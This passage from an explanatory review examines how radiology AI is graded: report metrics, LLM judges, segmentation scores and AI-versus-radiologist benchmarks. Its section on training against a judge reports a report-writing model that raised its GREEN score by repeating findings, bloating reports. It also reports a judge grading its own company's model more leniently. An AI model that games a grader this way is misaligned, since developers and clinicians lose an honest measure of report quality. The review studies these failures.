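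The grading rules, called CLARITY, divide a report into 12 categories, such as pneumothorax, pleural effusion, bones and foreign material. The radiologist decides whether each category is relevant for this patient and whether the report is correct, incorrect or missing something in that category. A report is admissible if it is correct in every relevant category. A draft would fail if it omitted the young man's pneumothorax but could pass if it omitted an old, healed rib fracture.

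By this standard, 39% of the drafts were admissible. The radiologists also graded the hospital's original reports, which serve as the reference for automatic metrics. The originals were much better than the drafts, but 30 of the 97 were inadmissible because they contained an error or omission that mattered.

Kontogeorgis and colleagues tested 14 versions of existing metrics. For each X-ray, they averaged a metric's scores over the ten drafts. They then calculated Spearman's rho between these averages and the shares of drafts that were admissible. GREEN, which uses a language model to list and count errors, had the highest correlation, at 0.70 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.80). RadCliQ and BERTScore came next, at just under 0.5. CheXbert F1 had a correlation of −0.13 (−0.34 to 0.09), so there was no sign that X-rays with higher scores had a larger share of admissible drafts.

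CheXbert F1 may agree poorly with radiologists partly because it penalizes errors heavily when an X-ray has few findings. If the reference has one label and the draft replaces it with another, the score is zero, even if neither finding matters. On an X-ray with six findings, a draft can match five and score over 0.9 while missing the one that needs treatment.

This matters in practice because developers have used CheXbert F1 to decide which drafts count as acceptable. Kontogeorgis and colleagues, for example, used it to tune two conformal prediction methods, which are statistical methods designed to offer a radiologist enough drafts to include an acceptable one with a chosen probability, in this case 70%. One method offered about five drafts per X-ray, and the radiologists found at least one of them admissible in 67% to 68% of cases. The other exceeded 70%, but only by offering nearly all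 ten drafts, which left the radiologist to choose among them.

All the X-rays in the study came from one collection and all the drafts from one model, and the metrics could rank differently on drafts from a different model. The 97 X-rays were those the radiologists finished in the time available, out of 293, rather than a random sample. Because the main analysis averages over ten drafts per X-ray, it shows that GREEN can identify the X-rays for which MedGemma wrote good drafts, but not that GREEN can pick the best of ten drafts for one patient.

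### Other tests put the metrics in a different order

Two other studies report Spearman's rho. In *ReportQA*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) used RadEvalX, a set of 100 draft chest X-ray reports in which two radiologists had counted the errors. In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to rate the 175 draft chest CT reports on which the metrics disagreed most.

| Metric | CLARITY (X-ray) | RadEvalX (X-ray) | CTest-Metric (CT) |
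|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| RadCliQ | 0.48 | 0.22 | not tested |
| BERTScore | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.26 to 0.35 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| BLEU | 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.17 | 0.26 to 0.35 |
| CheXbert | −0.13 | 0.38 | not tested |

GREEN ranks first in all three columns and BLEU is always near the bottom, but the order of the metrics in between varies. CheXbert's rank varies the most, from last in CLARITY to a close second on RadEvalX. This may be partly because researchers calculate more than one score from CheXbert. In the CLARITY study, a version that compares embeddings instead of labels had a correlation of 0.39.

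Sharma and colleagues also had a language model insert errors into correct CT reports, mostly wrong sides and reversed negations. With multiple errors in a report, GREEN fell by 0.61 and RadGraph F1 by 0.40, but BERTScore fell by only about 0.02. A reversed negation changes one word in a long report, and the other words still match. Schwartz and colleagues found that a report with no findings in it scored higher on BERTScore than the draft by MAIRA-2, a report-writing model from Microsoft, for about 91% of 150 X-rays.

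### When the reference report is wrong

Automatic scores differ from radiologists' judgments partly because the reference report can be wrong or incomplete. A draft can then lose marks for a correct finding, whether it is graded by a metric or by a person who sees only the text. If the draft and the reference both leave out a finding, comparing the two texts can't reveal the omission. In the CLARITY study, 31% of the original reports were inadmissible, so even a metric that measured agreement with the reference perfectly would often differ from the judgment of a radiologist who looks at the X-ray.

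But bad references can't be the whole explanation. ReXVal's radiologists worked from the same original reports as the metrics, yet BLEU did no better than chance on reports about the same X-ray.

### When all errors count the same

Most metrics also give little or no weight to how serious an error is. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) introduces RadJudge, a test of 30 cases in which three heart and chest radiologists agreed on how to rank several drafts. Some cases compare a draft that omits an urgent finding with one that invents a harmless finding. ROUGE-L matched the radiologists' ranking in 2 of the 30 cases, BLEU in 4, RadGraph F1 in 5, CheXbert in 8 and GREEN in 10.

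Three of the cases depend on the patient's age or the reason for the scan. Calcium in the wall of the aorta is normal at 75 but may need attention at 25, so leaving it out of a report can be trivial or serious. None of the older metrics passed any of these three cases, which is unsurprising because they usually take only the two reports as input.

RadJudge probably makes the older metrics look worse than they would on a random sample of drafts, where many differences are obvious. Baharoon and colleagues wrote its 30 cases to test difficult situations while developing their own metric, which passed all of them.

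### When radiologists write differently

Radiologists can describe the same X-ray findings in very different words. One may list every normal structure, while another writes "no acute abnormality". In *Reporting Practice Matters* (September 2026), Jeong, Li and colleagues measured how much these differences affect a model's score. They used OpenAI's o3 to rewrite reference reports in 12 ways, for example by shortening the normal findings, adding headings or replacing terms with synonyms. They then used o3 again to filter out rewrites that changed the clinical meaning.

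Thirteen radiologists then reviewed 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports. They found that only six pairs differed in a way that could change the patient's care, and they rated the rewritten report at least as realistic as the original in 93% of pairs. Any large change in a model's score therefore mostly reflects style.

Some changes were very large. In one example, a model's draft missed a granuloma (a small, usually harmless nodule) but correctly described the pleura as normal. The draft's GREEN score was 0.83 against the original reference and 0 against a rewritten reference that summarised the normal findings in more general terms.

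Jeong and colleagues repeated the comparison for nine models on four collections of X-rays. To put the metrics on a common scale, they divided each change in a model's average score by the metric's usual variation between models and collections. The typical spread of these changes was 0.74 for RadGraph F1, 0.51 for RadCliQ and 0.25 for GREEN.

Rewording the references affects models unequally, so it can change their ranking. MedVersa uses the word "cardiomediastinal" in 60% of its reports on one collection, while a small version of MedGemma uses it in fewer than 1% and describes the heart and the mediastinum (the middle of the chest) separately. When the references merged the two structures into one phrase, MedVersa's RadCliQ result improved by 0.07 and MedGemma's worsened by 0.13.

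Rewriting can reverse which model scores better. On MIMIC-CXR, a model called Libra scored significantly better on RadCliQ than another called CheXOne. After rewriting, Libra was significantly behind in six of the 12 styles, level in four and still ahead in two. A model with a narrow lead on such a metric may just write more like the radiologists at one hospital.

Jeong and colleagues recommend testing against several equivalent references and reporting how much the results vary. A hospital choosing a product could use references in its own style, since it may want drafts that follow local conventions. Jeong and colleagues scored only the findings section, so one of their 12 styles, which moves material between the findings and the impression, overstates the problem.

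A metric that is little affected by style can still disagree with experts. CheXbert F1 was among the steadiest metrics when Jeong and colleagues ranked models, but it did not track the radiologists' verdicts in the CLARITY study. Sharma and colleagues found that rewording hardly affected CRG, a label-based metric for CT reports, but that its scores correlated negatively with the clinicians' ratings.

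### RadRef: scoring a draft without a reference

Schwartz and colleagues' metric, RadRef, compares the draft with what another AI model finds on the X-ray, rather than with a reference report. A hospital could therefore also use it to check a draft before any radiologist has written a report.

For each of 69 possible findings, a version of MedGemma answers whether the finding is present and, separately, whether the chest is free of it. Averaging the two answers gives a probability and reduces the effect of any tendency to say yes to everything. A second model describes the X-ray five times without prompting. If it mentions a finding in four of the five descriptions, RadRef sets that finding's probability to at least 0.8.

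A language model then sorts the draft's statements. For each finding, the draft scores the probability minus 0.75 if it reports the finding, 0.25 minus the probability if it rules the finding out, and 0 if it doesn't mention it. If the probability of a pneumothorax is 0.9, for example, a draft scores 0.15 for reporting it, 0 for leaving it out, and −0.65 for ruling it out. RadRef gives more weight to findings that are relevant to the reason for the scan and to those the image model is confident about. It then divides the total by roughly the highest score that any report on that X-ray could get.

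On ReXVal, RadRef agreed with the radiologists on 73.1% of the pairs to which it gave different scores, compared with 73.9% for GREEN, which needs a reference. But RadRef gave identical scores to 38% of the pairs. If each tie counts as half an agreement, its agreement rate falls to 64.3%.

ReXVal contains no AI drafts, so Schwartz and colleagues ran a second test on 100 X-rays, each with its original report and one AI draft. Two radiologists, who did not know the scores, counted the omissions in both reports. RadRef's tau with their average count was 0.30, compared with 0.39 between the two radiologists. RadRef came fairly close to human agreement, but that agreement was low and both estimates are imprecise (0.10 to 0.47 for RadRef).

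RadRef has faults that a reference would partly correct. It ignores the side and severity of a finding, so "small left pneumothorax" would earn the same credit as the correct report. It also depends heavily on the image model. With a smaller version of MedGemma, agreement on ReXVal fell from 73% to 43%. Even with the better model, 23% of radiologists' own reports scored below zero, the score for a blank page. Some of those reports may have been wrong, but it is unlikely that so many were worse than no report. RadRef could also miss an error if the models that write and check the draft misread the X-ray in the same way.

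### Synthetic images

Automatic scores for synthetic scans can also miss important errors. If a real scan of the same patient exists, developers can compare the two images directly. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is based on the average squared difference between matching pixels, and the structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local patterns. Most of an image is usually healthy tissue or background, so a missing tumour may barely change either score.

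Bhattacharya, Garcia Camargo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical plausibility of generative AI-Synthesized imaging*, compared SSIM with radiologists' ratings of synthetic chest X-rays and brain MRI scans, based on 70 patients. The models ranked similarly on both measures. Their own brain model had a higher SSIM than an existing one (0.33 against 0.22), and radiologists also preferred their models. But the absolute scores were very different, with an SSIM of 0.48 out of 1 for their X-ray model and radiologists' ratings of 3.5 to 3.7 out of 4 for their models' anatomy. The older models often produced images that looked plausible but misrepresented the anatomy or the disease.

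If no matching scan exists, developers usually report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of synthetic images with a set of real ones. A network trained on everyday photographs turns each image into a long list of numbers, and FID measures how far apart the two sets of lists are, so lower is better. If each list held only one number, FID would be the squared difference between the two sets' averages plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. Shuffling the synthetic scans among the patients would leave FID unchanged, so a low FID can't show that any scan matches its patient.

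A good FID doesn't guarantee realistic images. *M3-Score* (2026) describes an experiment by Kelkar and colleagues, who trained a generator on simulated medical images with known statistical properties. The generator achieved a good FID but failed to reproduce properties that matter for the quality of individual images.

Replacing the network trained on photographs with one trained on medical scans doesn't reliably improve agreement with radiologists. In *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024), three readers rated synthetic mammograms, and a distance based on a medical network did not match their ratings well. The researchers suggest that the network responded to small local patterns that hardly affected the readers' overall impression. By contrast, *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation* (2023) found a significant correlation between experts' ratings of realism and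 a distance based on a different network trained on everyday photographs.

### Outlines of tumours and organs

For software that traces a tumour or an organ, the usual metric is the Dice score. It is twice the area that the software and the expert both marked, divided by the sum of the areas each marked. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines.

A program can have a high Dice score and still measure tumour volume inaccurately. Suppose an expert marks 100 millilitres of tumour. One program also marks 100 millilitres, of which 80 overlap with the expert's, so its Dice score is 0.80 and its total volume is exactly right. Another marks 90 millilitres, all inside the expert's outline, so its Dice score is 0.95 but its volume is 10% too low. The first program gives a better figure, by luck, to a doctor tracking the total amount of tumour, but the second is much better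 for aiming radiotherapy.

*Lesion Overlap Ranks PET Segmentation Models but Does Not Certify Patient-Level Tumor* (2026) found this problem in PET scans, which show how actively tissue uses a tracer such as sugar. Models with higher average Dice scores measured tumour volume more accurately on average. But among 489 patients assessed with one model, a patient's Dice score was almost unrelated to the volume error in millilitres (rho −0.08). Dice was therefore useful for choosing a model but not for deciding whether to trust its measurement for a particular patient.

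Dice also depends on who drew the reference. In *Segmentation with Multiple Acceptable Annotations* (2021), which used ultrasound images of the heart, the same outline could score below 0.77 against one cardiologist's drawing and above 0.86 against another's. Dice predicted which outlines needed correction by hand with an AUC of 0.86. A modified score that accepts the range of the cardiologists' drawings had an AUC of 0.94.

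Researchers can also ask radiologists whether an outline is good enough. In *Opportunistic Promptable Segmentation* (2026), two radiologists rated tumour outlines on CT as usable for clinical measurements without changes, after minor changes or only after major ones. These ratings take longer to collect than Dice scores, but a hospital can use them to estimate how much correction the software's outlines would need.

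## Can a language model do the grading instead?

A large language model can read a draft beside the reference report, list the differences and rate how much each one matters. Researchers call such a model an LLM judge. It does roughly what the ReXVal radiologists did, but in seconds. One such judge, GREEN, agreed with radiologists more closely than any other metric did in the CLARITY study.

### GREEN counts errors

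Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports. For each pair, GPT-4 counted the findings that matched and sorted the errors into ReXVal's six types, with separate counts for clinically significant and insignificant errors. The team then trained a much smaller model to give the same answers, which a hospital can run without sending patients' reports to an outside company. The score uses two of the counts:

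GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

Suppose the reference reports a pneumothorax and a pleural effusion. The draft reports the effusion, misses the pneumothorax and invents a lung nodule. With one match and two significant errors, the score is 1/3. The score would be the same if the draft had found the pneumothorax and missed the effusion, because all significant errors count equally. A correct statement that the heart is normal could count as another match and raise the score to 2/4.

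GREEN also explains each error in words and picks out the most typical explanations. A developer can then see, for example, that a model keeps reporting small right-sided effusions that aren't there.

### CRIMSON weighs them

CRIMSON, which Baharoon and colleagues released in March 2026, leaves out normal findings because radiologists differ in how many they mention. GPT-5.2 extracts the abnormal findings from both reports and gives each a weight, following rules the team developed with chest radiologists.

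| Weight | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Urgent | Tension pneumothorax |
| 0.5 | Needs action, but not urgently | Lung nodule |
| 0.25 | Needs no action but is worth recording | Extra rib at the base of the neck |
| 0 | Harmless or expected | Age-related wear of the spine |

A finding's weight can depend on the patient's age and the reason for the scan. For example, calcium in the aorta has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but may have a weight of 0.5 in a 25-year-old.

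If a finding appears in both reports, GPT-5.2 compares details such as its side, size and severity. Each mistake that could change treatment adds a penalty of 0.5. For a finding with weight w:

credit = w × w / (w + penalties)

The score is the total credit minus the weight of any invented findings, divided by the total weight of the findings in the reference. In the example, the pneumothorax weighs 1 and the effusion 0.5, so the reference totals 1.5. The draft earns 0.5 for the effusion and loses 0.5 for the invented nodule, so it scores (0.5 − 0.5)/1.5 = 0. A normal template, which is a standard report with no abnormal findings, would also score 0.

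If the draft also puts the effusion on the wrong side, the credit falls to 0.5 × 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25. The credit is now less than the weight of the invented findings, so the score is negative and is calculated as −A/(1 + A), where A is that weight minus the credit. This formula keeps the score above −1 however many findings a draft invents. Here A is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so the score is −0.25/1.25 = −0.2. Baharoon and colleagues interpret a negative score to mean that a radiologist would probably spend more effort correcting the draft than filling in a normal template.

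A score of 0 can result from very different situations. A missed finding earns no credit but has no further penalty, so the draft with the correct effusion and the invented nodule scores 0 whether it missed a pneumothorax or the patient never had one.

Partial credit can also seem too generous. The young man's draft, which puts his pneumothorax on the wrong side, would score 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67 if the pneumothorax has a weight of 1, even though the error is clinically significant. Baharoon and colleagues argue that such a draft still directs the radiologist's attention to the abnormality. This justifies partial credit only if a radiologist carefully checks every draft.

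### RadMatch keeps a record of each decision

CRIMSON does all of its extracting, matching and grading in one request to the language model. RadMatch, which Corbière and colleagues released in September 2026, splits the work into three stages:

1. A language model extracts the findings from each report separately and labels each one critical, urgent, notable or routine. It includes normal findings, because "no pulmonary embolism" is critical if the doctor ordered the scan to look for one.
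2. The model matches findings that describe the same abnormality. "Bilateral effusions" can match two separate statements about the left and right lungs. A left pneumothorax matches a right one, so a wrong side counts as one error instead of an omission plus an invention. Software checks that every finding is accounted for and repeats the request if it isn't.
3. Fixed rules compare details such as the side, and the model grades others, such as severity and diagnosis.

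The main result is the number of errors involving anything above routine. A radiologist can trace every error to particular statements in the two reports, so one who disagrees with the count can see which decision to overrule.

### How closely the judges agree with radiologists

Baharoon and colleagues compared CRIMSON scores with the number of significant errors that radiologists counted in ReXVal. Each report had four candidates, each the best match according to a different older metric, so the table gives Kendall's tau separately for each metric's 50 candidates.

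| Metric used to choose the candidates | GREEN | CRIMSON | CRIMSON, weighted errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| BERTScore | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| RadGraph | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

CRIMSON's score is ahead of GREEN's in two sets and behind in two, but with 50 reports per set, the gaps are too small to mean much. The last column shows the sum of the weighted errors without converting it to a score. This sum agrees better with the radiologists, probably in part because they also counted errors and gave no credit for correct findings.

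CRIMSON passed all 30 RadJudge cases, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because its developers, Baharoon and colleagues, wrote the cases. The cases cover ten categories, with three in each. GREEN passed all three about location but none about normal findings or the severity of errors, which CRIMSON's developers designed it to handle. The radiologists' agreement on the rankings suggests the design is sensible, but a fair comparison would need cases written by someone else.

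On RadPref, which the same team built, Corbière and colleagues compared the gap between two drafts' scores with the gap between radiologists' ratings of those drafts. CRIMSON and RadMatch tied, each with a tau of 0.64.

RadMatch matched radiologists' error counts more closely than CRIMSON did. The last column shows how well the radiologists agreed with each other.

| Radiologists' count | GREEN | CRIMSON | RadMatch | Between radiologists |
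|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, all errors | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| RadPref, all errors | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| RadPref, significant errors | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, all errors | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, significant errors | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Some of RadMatch's lead comes from comparing its error count with a score. GREEN's total error count had already reached an agreement of 0.79 on ReXVal in 2024. RadMatch's three stages also add little agreement by themselves. When Corbière and colleagues asked the same language model, Gemma 4 31B, how many significant errors a draft contained, its answers reached 0.81 on ReXVal and 0.66 for all errors on the CT reports, where RadMatch had 0.53. However, on the CT reports these answers did not separate serious errors from trivial ones, following the radiologists' insignificant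 errors (0.46) about as closely as their significant ones (0.42). RadMatch's count of significant errors followed the insignificant errors much less closely (0.17) than the significant ones (0.45).

ReXVal is also an easier test than it looks, because a draft's word count alone correlates with its number of errors almost as strongly as GREEN does (tau of 0.59 versus 0.63). In MetricEval-BodyCT, where the three versions of each CT report have similar lengths, tau is 0.02 for word count and 0.16 for GREEN. GREEN's result may be lower there partly because researchers developed it mainly on chest X-rays.

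### Why disagreement between radiologists limits these tests

Suppose a draft report describes a small kidney cyst that doesn't exist, and one radiologist calls the error significant while another doesn't. An LLM judge will disagree with one of them however it rates the error. If radiologists often differ in this way, even an excellent judge will show only mediocre agreement with them, and the test can't show whether the judge is wrong when it differs from a particular radiologist.

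Ostmeier and colleagues treat agreement between experts as an upper bound for this reason, but a judge can exceed it. On significant CT errors, RadMatch reached 0.45 agreement with the radiologists, who reached 0.40 with each other. Each radiologist has habits that the other doesn't share, so a judge without those habits can agree with both better than they agree with each other. The effect is easiest to calculate for Pearson correlation. If two radiologists' counts correlate at 0.40 and their habits are unrelated, a judge that captured exactly what they have in common would correlate with each of them at √0.40, or about 0.63.

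RadMatch's 0.45 therefore shows only that its count of significant errors is about as close to one radiologist's count as another radiologist's would be, and two radiologists' counts are often far apart. It doesn't show that RadMatch recognises significant errors better than a radiologist. Matching the radiologists means more for total errors in ReXVal, where they agreed much better. Even that level of agreement is uncertain, because Ostmeier and colleagues report 0.81 in one analysis and 0.48 to 0.64 in another for the same six radiologists.

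### Radiologists check the judge's decisions

Radiologists can also check a judge's individual decisions. Corbière and colleagues had three radiologists review RadMatch's work on 60 studies, 20 each. The radiologists confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted.

The radiologists agreed with RadMatch less about which errors were serious. Of the 100 errors that RadMatch marked as significant, they kept 75, downgraded 21 to insignificant and rejected 4. They also identified 13 significant errors that RadMatch had marked as insignificant or not recorded. In 53 of the 60 studies, their corrected count of significant errors differed from RadMatch's by at most one.

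Only one radiologist reviewed each study, and that radiologist saw RadMatch's decisions before giving an opinion. The radiologists would probably have agreed with RadMatch less if they had started from the two reports alone.

### Serious errors that a judge misses

*BrainTRACE* (Lan, Fan and colleagues, released October 2026) tests whether models can answer questions about a patient's successive brain MRI scans. GPT-4o grades the written answers against a list of required facts and disqualifying errors. Two neuroradiologists independently graded 60 answers about 10 patients with tumours, without seeing GPT-4o's grades.

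The judge raised no false alarms about critical errors, but it caught only 48% of those that one neuroradiologist flagged and 54% of those that the other flagged. These percentages imply that the judge flagged 15 answers, while the neuroradiologists flagged 31 and 28. The two neuroradiologists agreed with each other much more (kappa 0.77) than either did with the judge (0.48 and 0.55).

The judge did better on a five-point scale of overall quality, where its weighted kappa was 0.74 with one neuroradiologist and 0.65 with the other. A judge can be fairly good at ranking answers by quality and still miss half of the dangerous ones. If it flagged critical errors in 10% of a model's answers, the true figure could be about 20%. The test covered short answers instead of whole reports. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer judges may well miss less.

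The choice of judge can also favour particular models. Lan and colleagues had three judges grade the same 52 answers from GPT-5.4. GPT-4o, which comes from the same company, passed 33% of them, while judges from Google and Anthropic each passed 15%. The judges' pass rates were closer on answers from other companies' models. GPT-5.4 led the full ranking of written answers with a pass rate of 19.8%, ahead of 14.4% for the next model, so this much leniency could have decided first place.

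LLM judges of whole reports also miscount errors. Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, found that most judges counted too many in drafts with fewer than six errors and too few in drafts with more. When the researchers deleted two or three findings from a report, every judge they tested undercounted the omissions.

They also found CRIMSON less accurate than GREEN on two other sets of expert grades, with each of the three language models they used to run both metrics. On a set covering nine types of imaging, tau was 0.22 to 0.30 for CRIMSON and 0.34 to 0.43 for GREEN. CRIMSON's rules are for chest X-rays, which may explain some of this gap, but GREEN was also more accurate on the other set, which contains only chest X-rays. Corbière and colleagues found CRIMSON more accurate than GREEN on a larger version of that chest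 X-ray set, but they ran CRIMSON with GPT-5.2 and GREEN with the small model that Ostmeier and colleagues trained for it. A metric's rank evidently depends on both its formula and the language model that runs it.

### Training a model to please the judge

A developer can also use a judge to train a report-writing model. Weaknesses in the judge then matter more, because training favours whatever raises the score. For example, a draft with one correct finding and one significant error has a GREEN score of 1/2. If the draft states the correct finding three times and GREEN counts each repetition, the score rises to 3/4.

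In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) had CheXagent write four draft reports for each of 80,000 chest X-rays. They used GREEN to pick the best and worst of each four, then trained CheXagent to prefer the best. In the most extreme case, the average report grew from 56 words to 140, mostly through repetition. Radiologists' own reports averaged 58 words.

The problem did not appear with a newer version of CheXagent, whose reports grew from 47 words to 61, closer to the radiologists' average. Hein and colleagues also devised a correction that divides a draft's GREEN score by its length relative to the reference when the draft is longer. When they used the corrected score to choose the training settings, the 140-word average fell to 69. Training improved the reports' CheXbert scores, but a radiologist reviewed drafts for only three X-rays, so the study is weak evidence that the reports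 became more useful to doctors.

Repetition affects RadMatch less than GREEN. When Corbière and colleagues repeated the text of every ReXVal candidate report, the GREEN score rose by 0.08 on average, while RadMatch's error count barely changed. But when a metric only counts errors, a model can score well by reporting very little.

### Most CT models do worse than a normal template

Corbière and colleagues used this weakness to set a minimum standard. They took a normal report from each training collection, or assembled one from common normal sentences, and submitted the same text for every patient without looking at any scan. They then counted significant errors in this template and in the reports of 13 CT models on four collections of scans. Not every model ran on every collection, which gave 41 pairs of model and collection. In 38 of them, the model made significantly more errors than the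 template. One model matched the template, and two results were better, both on chest CT scans from CT-RATE (1.67 and 1.91 errors per report, against 2.11 for the template).

The template misses every abnormality, so a model can beat it only by reporting more real findings than false ones. No CT model correctly reported more than 38% of the significant findings in the reference reports, and the models added between 0.4 and 3.2 unsupported significant claims per report. Some of these claims had little to do with the scan. One model, Merlin, reported that the patient's womb had been removed in 84% of the cases in one collection, including 86% of those whose reference report described a prostate.

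Chest X-ray models did better, beating the template in 6 of 30 combinations. The best model on MIMIC-CXR made 2.08 errors per report, compared with 2.53 for the template.

The CT result depends on which combinations are included and how errors are weighted. In 27 of the 41 combinations, the model was tested on a collection it had not been trained on, and all 27 did worse than the template. Of the other 14, 11 did worse. Invented and missed findings also counted equally. If an invented finding counted half as much as a missed one, which might suit a hospital where a radiologist deletes false findings from every draft, seven combinations would beat the template instead of two.

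Some "invented" findings may also be real abnormalities that the original radiologist left out. On one abdominal collection, the best model would match the template if just 3% of the model's unsupported claims were not errors. On two other collections, 43% and 69% would have to be, so incomplete references are unlikely to explain the whole result. The template is still not a good report, because it would miss the young man's pneumothorax and he would be sent home with it.

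### How many expert-graded cases a judge needs

The number of graded cases needed depends on whether they are used to improve the judge or to measure how good it is. A few can be enough to improve it. When Bologna and colleagues added graded examples to the instructions for GPT-4.1 mini, its tau on the set with nine types of imaging rose from 0.445 to 0.479 with three examples and to 0.490 with ten. They also used 500 graded cases to find the best way to combine three judges. The combination reached a tau of 0.509, compared with 0.463 for the best single judge.

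Training a smaller model on 1,486 graded cases gave the best result, 0.578, but the same model reached only 0.185 on the chest X-ray set, where GPT-4.1 mini had reached about 0.36 with no examples. A hospital that trains its own judge should therefore use cases that resemble the reports it wants to grade.

Measuring how many serious errors a judge misses takes more cases. To estimate the share p that it catches to within a margin d, researchers need roughly this many serious errors identified by experts:

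n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

If a judge catches about half of serious errors, measuring its detection rate to within 10 percentage points requires a sample of 96 such errors. If one draft in five contains a serious error, experts would have to grade about 480 drafts to find that many. In BrainTRACE, one neuroradiologist flagged 31 critical errors and the judge caught 15 of them, so the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 30% to 67%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the 60 answers came from only 10 patients.

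The cases used for this measurement have to be separate from those used to improve the judge, and a hospital should repeat the measurement if it changes the underlying language model. On the same CT reports, RadMatch counted an average of 2.18 errors per draft with Gemma 4 31B and 2.91 with GPT-4.1, although the two agreed with radiologists about equally well. If the hospital accepted only drafts with no more than two errors, switching from Gemma to GPT-4.1 would by itself lead it to reject many more drafts.

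## How do AI models compare with radiologists on the same cases?

Researchers give an AI model and unaided radiologists the same test because high marks for an AI's draft report don't show whether a radiologist would have done better with the same scan. The result depends partly on which cases the researchers choose and how much of each case they show to the model and the radiologists.

### How a test can favour one side

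The choice of cases can change how a model compares with radiologists. Suppose radiologists solve 80 of 100 cases and a model solves 70, including 10 that the radiologists get wrong. If the researchers drop the 20 cases that the radiologists got wrong, the radiologists score 100% and the model scores 75% (60 of 80), so the radiologists' lead grows from 10 to 25 percentage points. Few researchers would do this openly, but some include a case only if experts can agree on the diagnosis from the images, which has a similar but weaker effect. A collection of cancers that radiologists missed and biopsies later confirmed would favour the model instead.

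Radiologists and models may also get less information in a test than they would in a hospital. A radiologist who knows that a young man has sudden pain on the right side of his chest will look carefully at the top of his right lung. A test that shows only the X-ray deprives her of that clue but doesn't affect a model that takes only images. Including a detailed history can give a chatbot too much help, because it may work out the diagnosis from the text.

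Many tests show one image from a scan that contains hundreds, so whoever picked the image has already done part of the radiologist's job of finding the abnormality. In *ABRA* (2026), eight general models had to operate a scan viewer. When the researchers supplied the correct findings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got a perfect outcome score for marking them in the viewer. When it had to find them itself, its score fell to 0.02 out of 1, and the best of the eight models reached only 0.25.

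Time limits in a comparison study affect only the radiologists. A radiologist who has two minutes for a scan that usually takes her twenty will miss more, and she may also try less hard because no patient depends on her answer. However, she can read each case without the phone calls that interrupt her in clinical work.

Public test cases can inflate the scores of general models, because the online material these models learn from may have included the cases and their answers. *Automated Report-Derived Oncology VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists such leaks among the weaknesses of existing benchmarks. If a model has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 questions and can solve half of the other 70, it scores 65%, but it would score 50% on new cases.

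### Radiology's Last Exam

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of RadLE, a deliberately difficult test from Ashoka University in India. Radiologists and trainees at several institutions contributed cases, and two experienced radiologists chose 50 of them: 24 CT images, 13 MRI images and 13 X-rays. Each case had to have one clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone, which probably helped the radiologists who took the test.

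Datta and colleagues asked four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five general AI models for a single diagnosis per case, without giving them any patient history. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct one half a point. The team ran each model three times in August 2025 and averaged the scores. They have kept the cases private so that future models can't learn the answers, and a reverse image search found no copies online.

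The radiologists scored 83%, the trainees 45% and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, 30%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%. The 95% interval for GPT-5 is wide, from 20% to 42%, because there were so few cases, but even its upper end is far below the radiologists' score.

The last column of the table averages the scores for the three types of image, weighted by the number of cases. The trainees' score in that column is doubtful because it is lower than their score for every type of image, and an average can't be lower than all the scores it combines.

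| | Reported overall | CT | MRI | X-ray | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% | 79% | 98% | 89% | 87% |
| Trainees | 45% | 57% | 58% | 53% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 22% | 45% | 31% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 35% | 22% | 29% |

An overall score can't be lower than all of its parts, so at least one of the trainees' figures must be wrong. The models' figures are consistent.

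When Datta and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high in a separate run, its average response time rose from 10 to 66 seconds, but its accuracy rose only from 25% to 26%. Many of its errors were in perception. In one case, it missed a bulge at the lower end of a ureter, the tube from the kidney to the bladder, and described cysts in normal kidneys. Some errors may have come from the test itself. GPT-5's written reasoning on a foot scan identified two abnormal joins between bones, but its answer named only one, probably because the instructions asked for a single diagnosis.

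In November 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues tested Google's newer model on the same 50 cases in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The model scored 51% in one run through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through Google's programming interface (59%, 52% and 60%).

This was a large improvement in about three months. Gemini 3 Pro had probably overtaken the trainees if they scored 45%, but it was roughly level with them if they scored 56%, as their results by image type imply. The score from a single run on 50 cases is also uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction. Neither problem is large enough to explain the radiologists' lead.

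### RadLE 2.0 penalises confident mistakes

The second version came out in mid-2026. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, it has 200 cases and compares 16 models with a panel of radiologists. Each answer comes with a confidence rating from 0 to 4. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" is allowed and scores zero.

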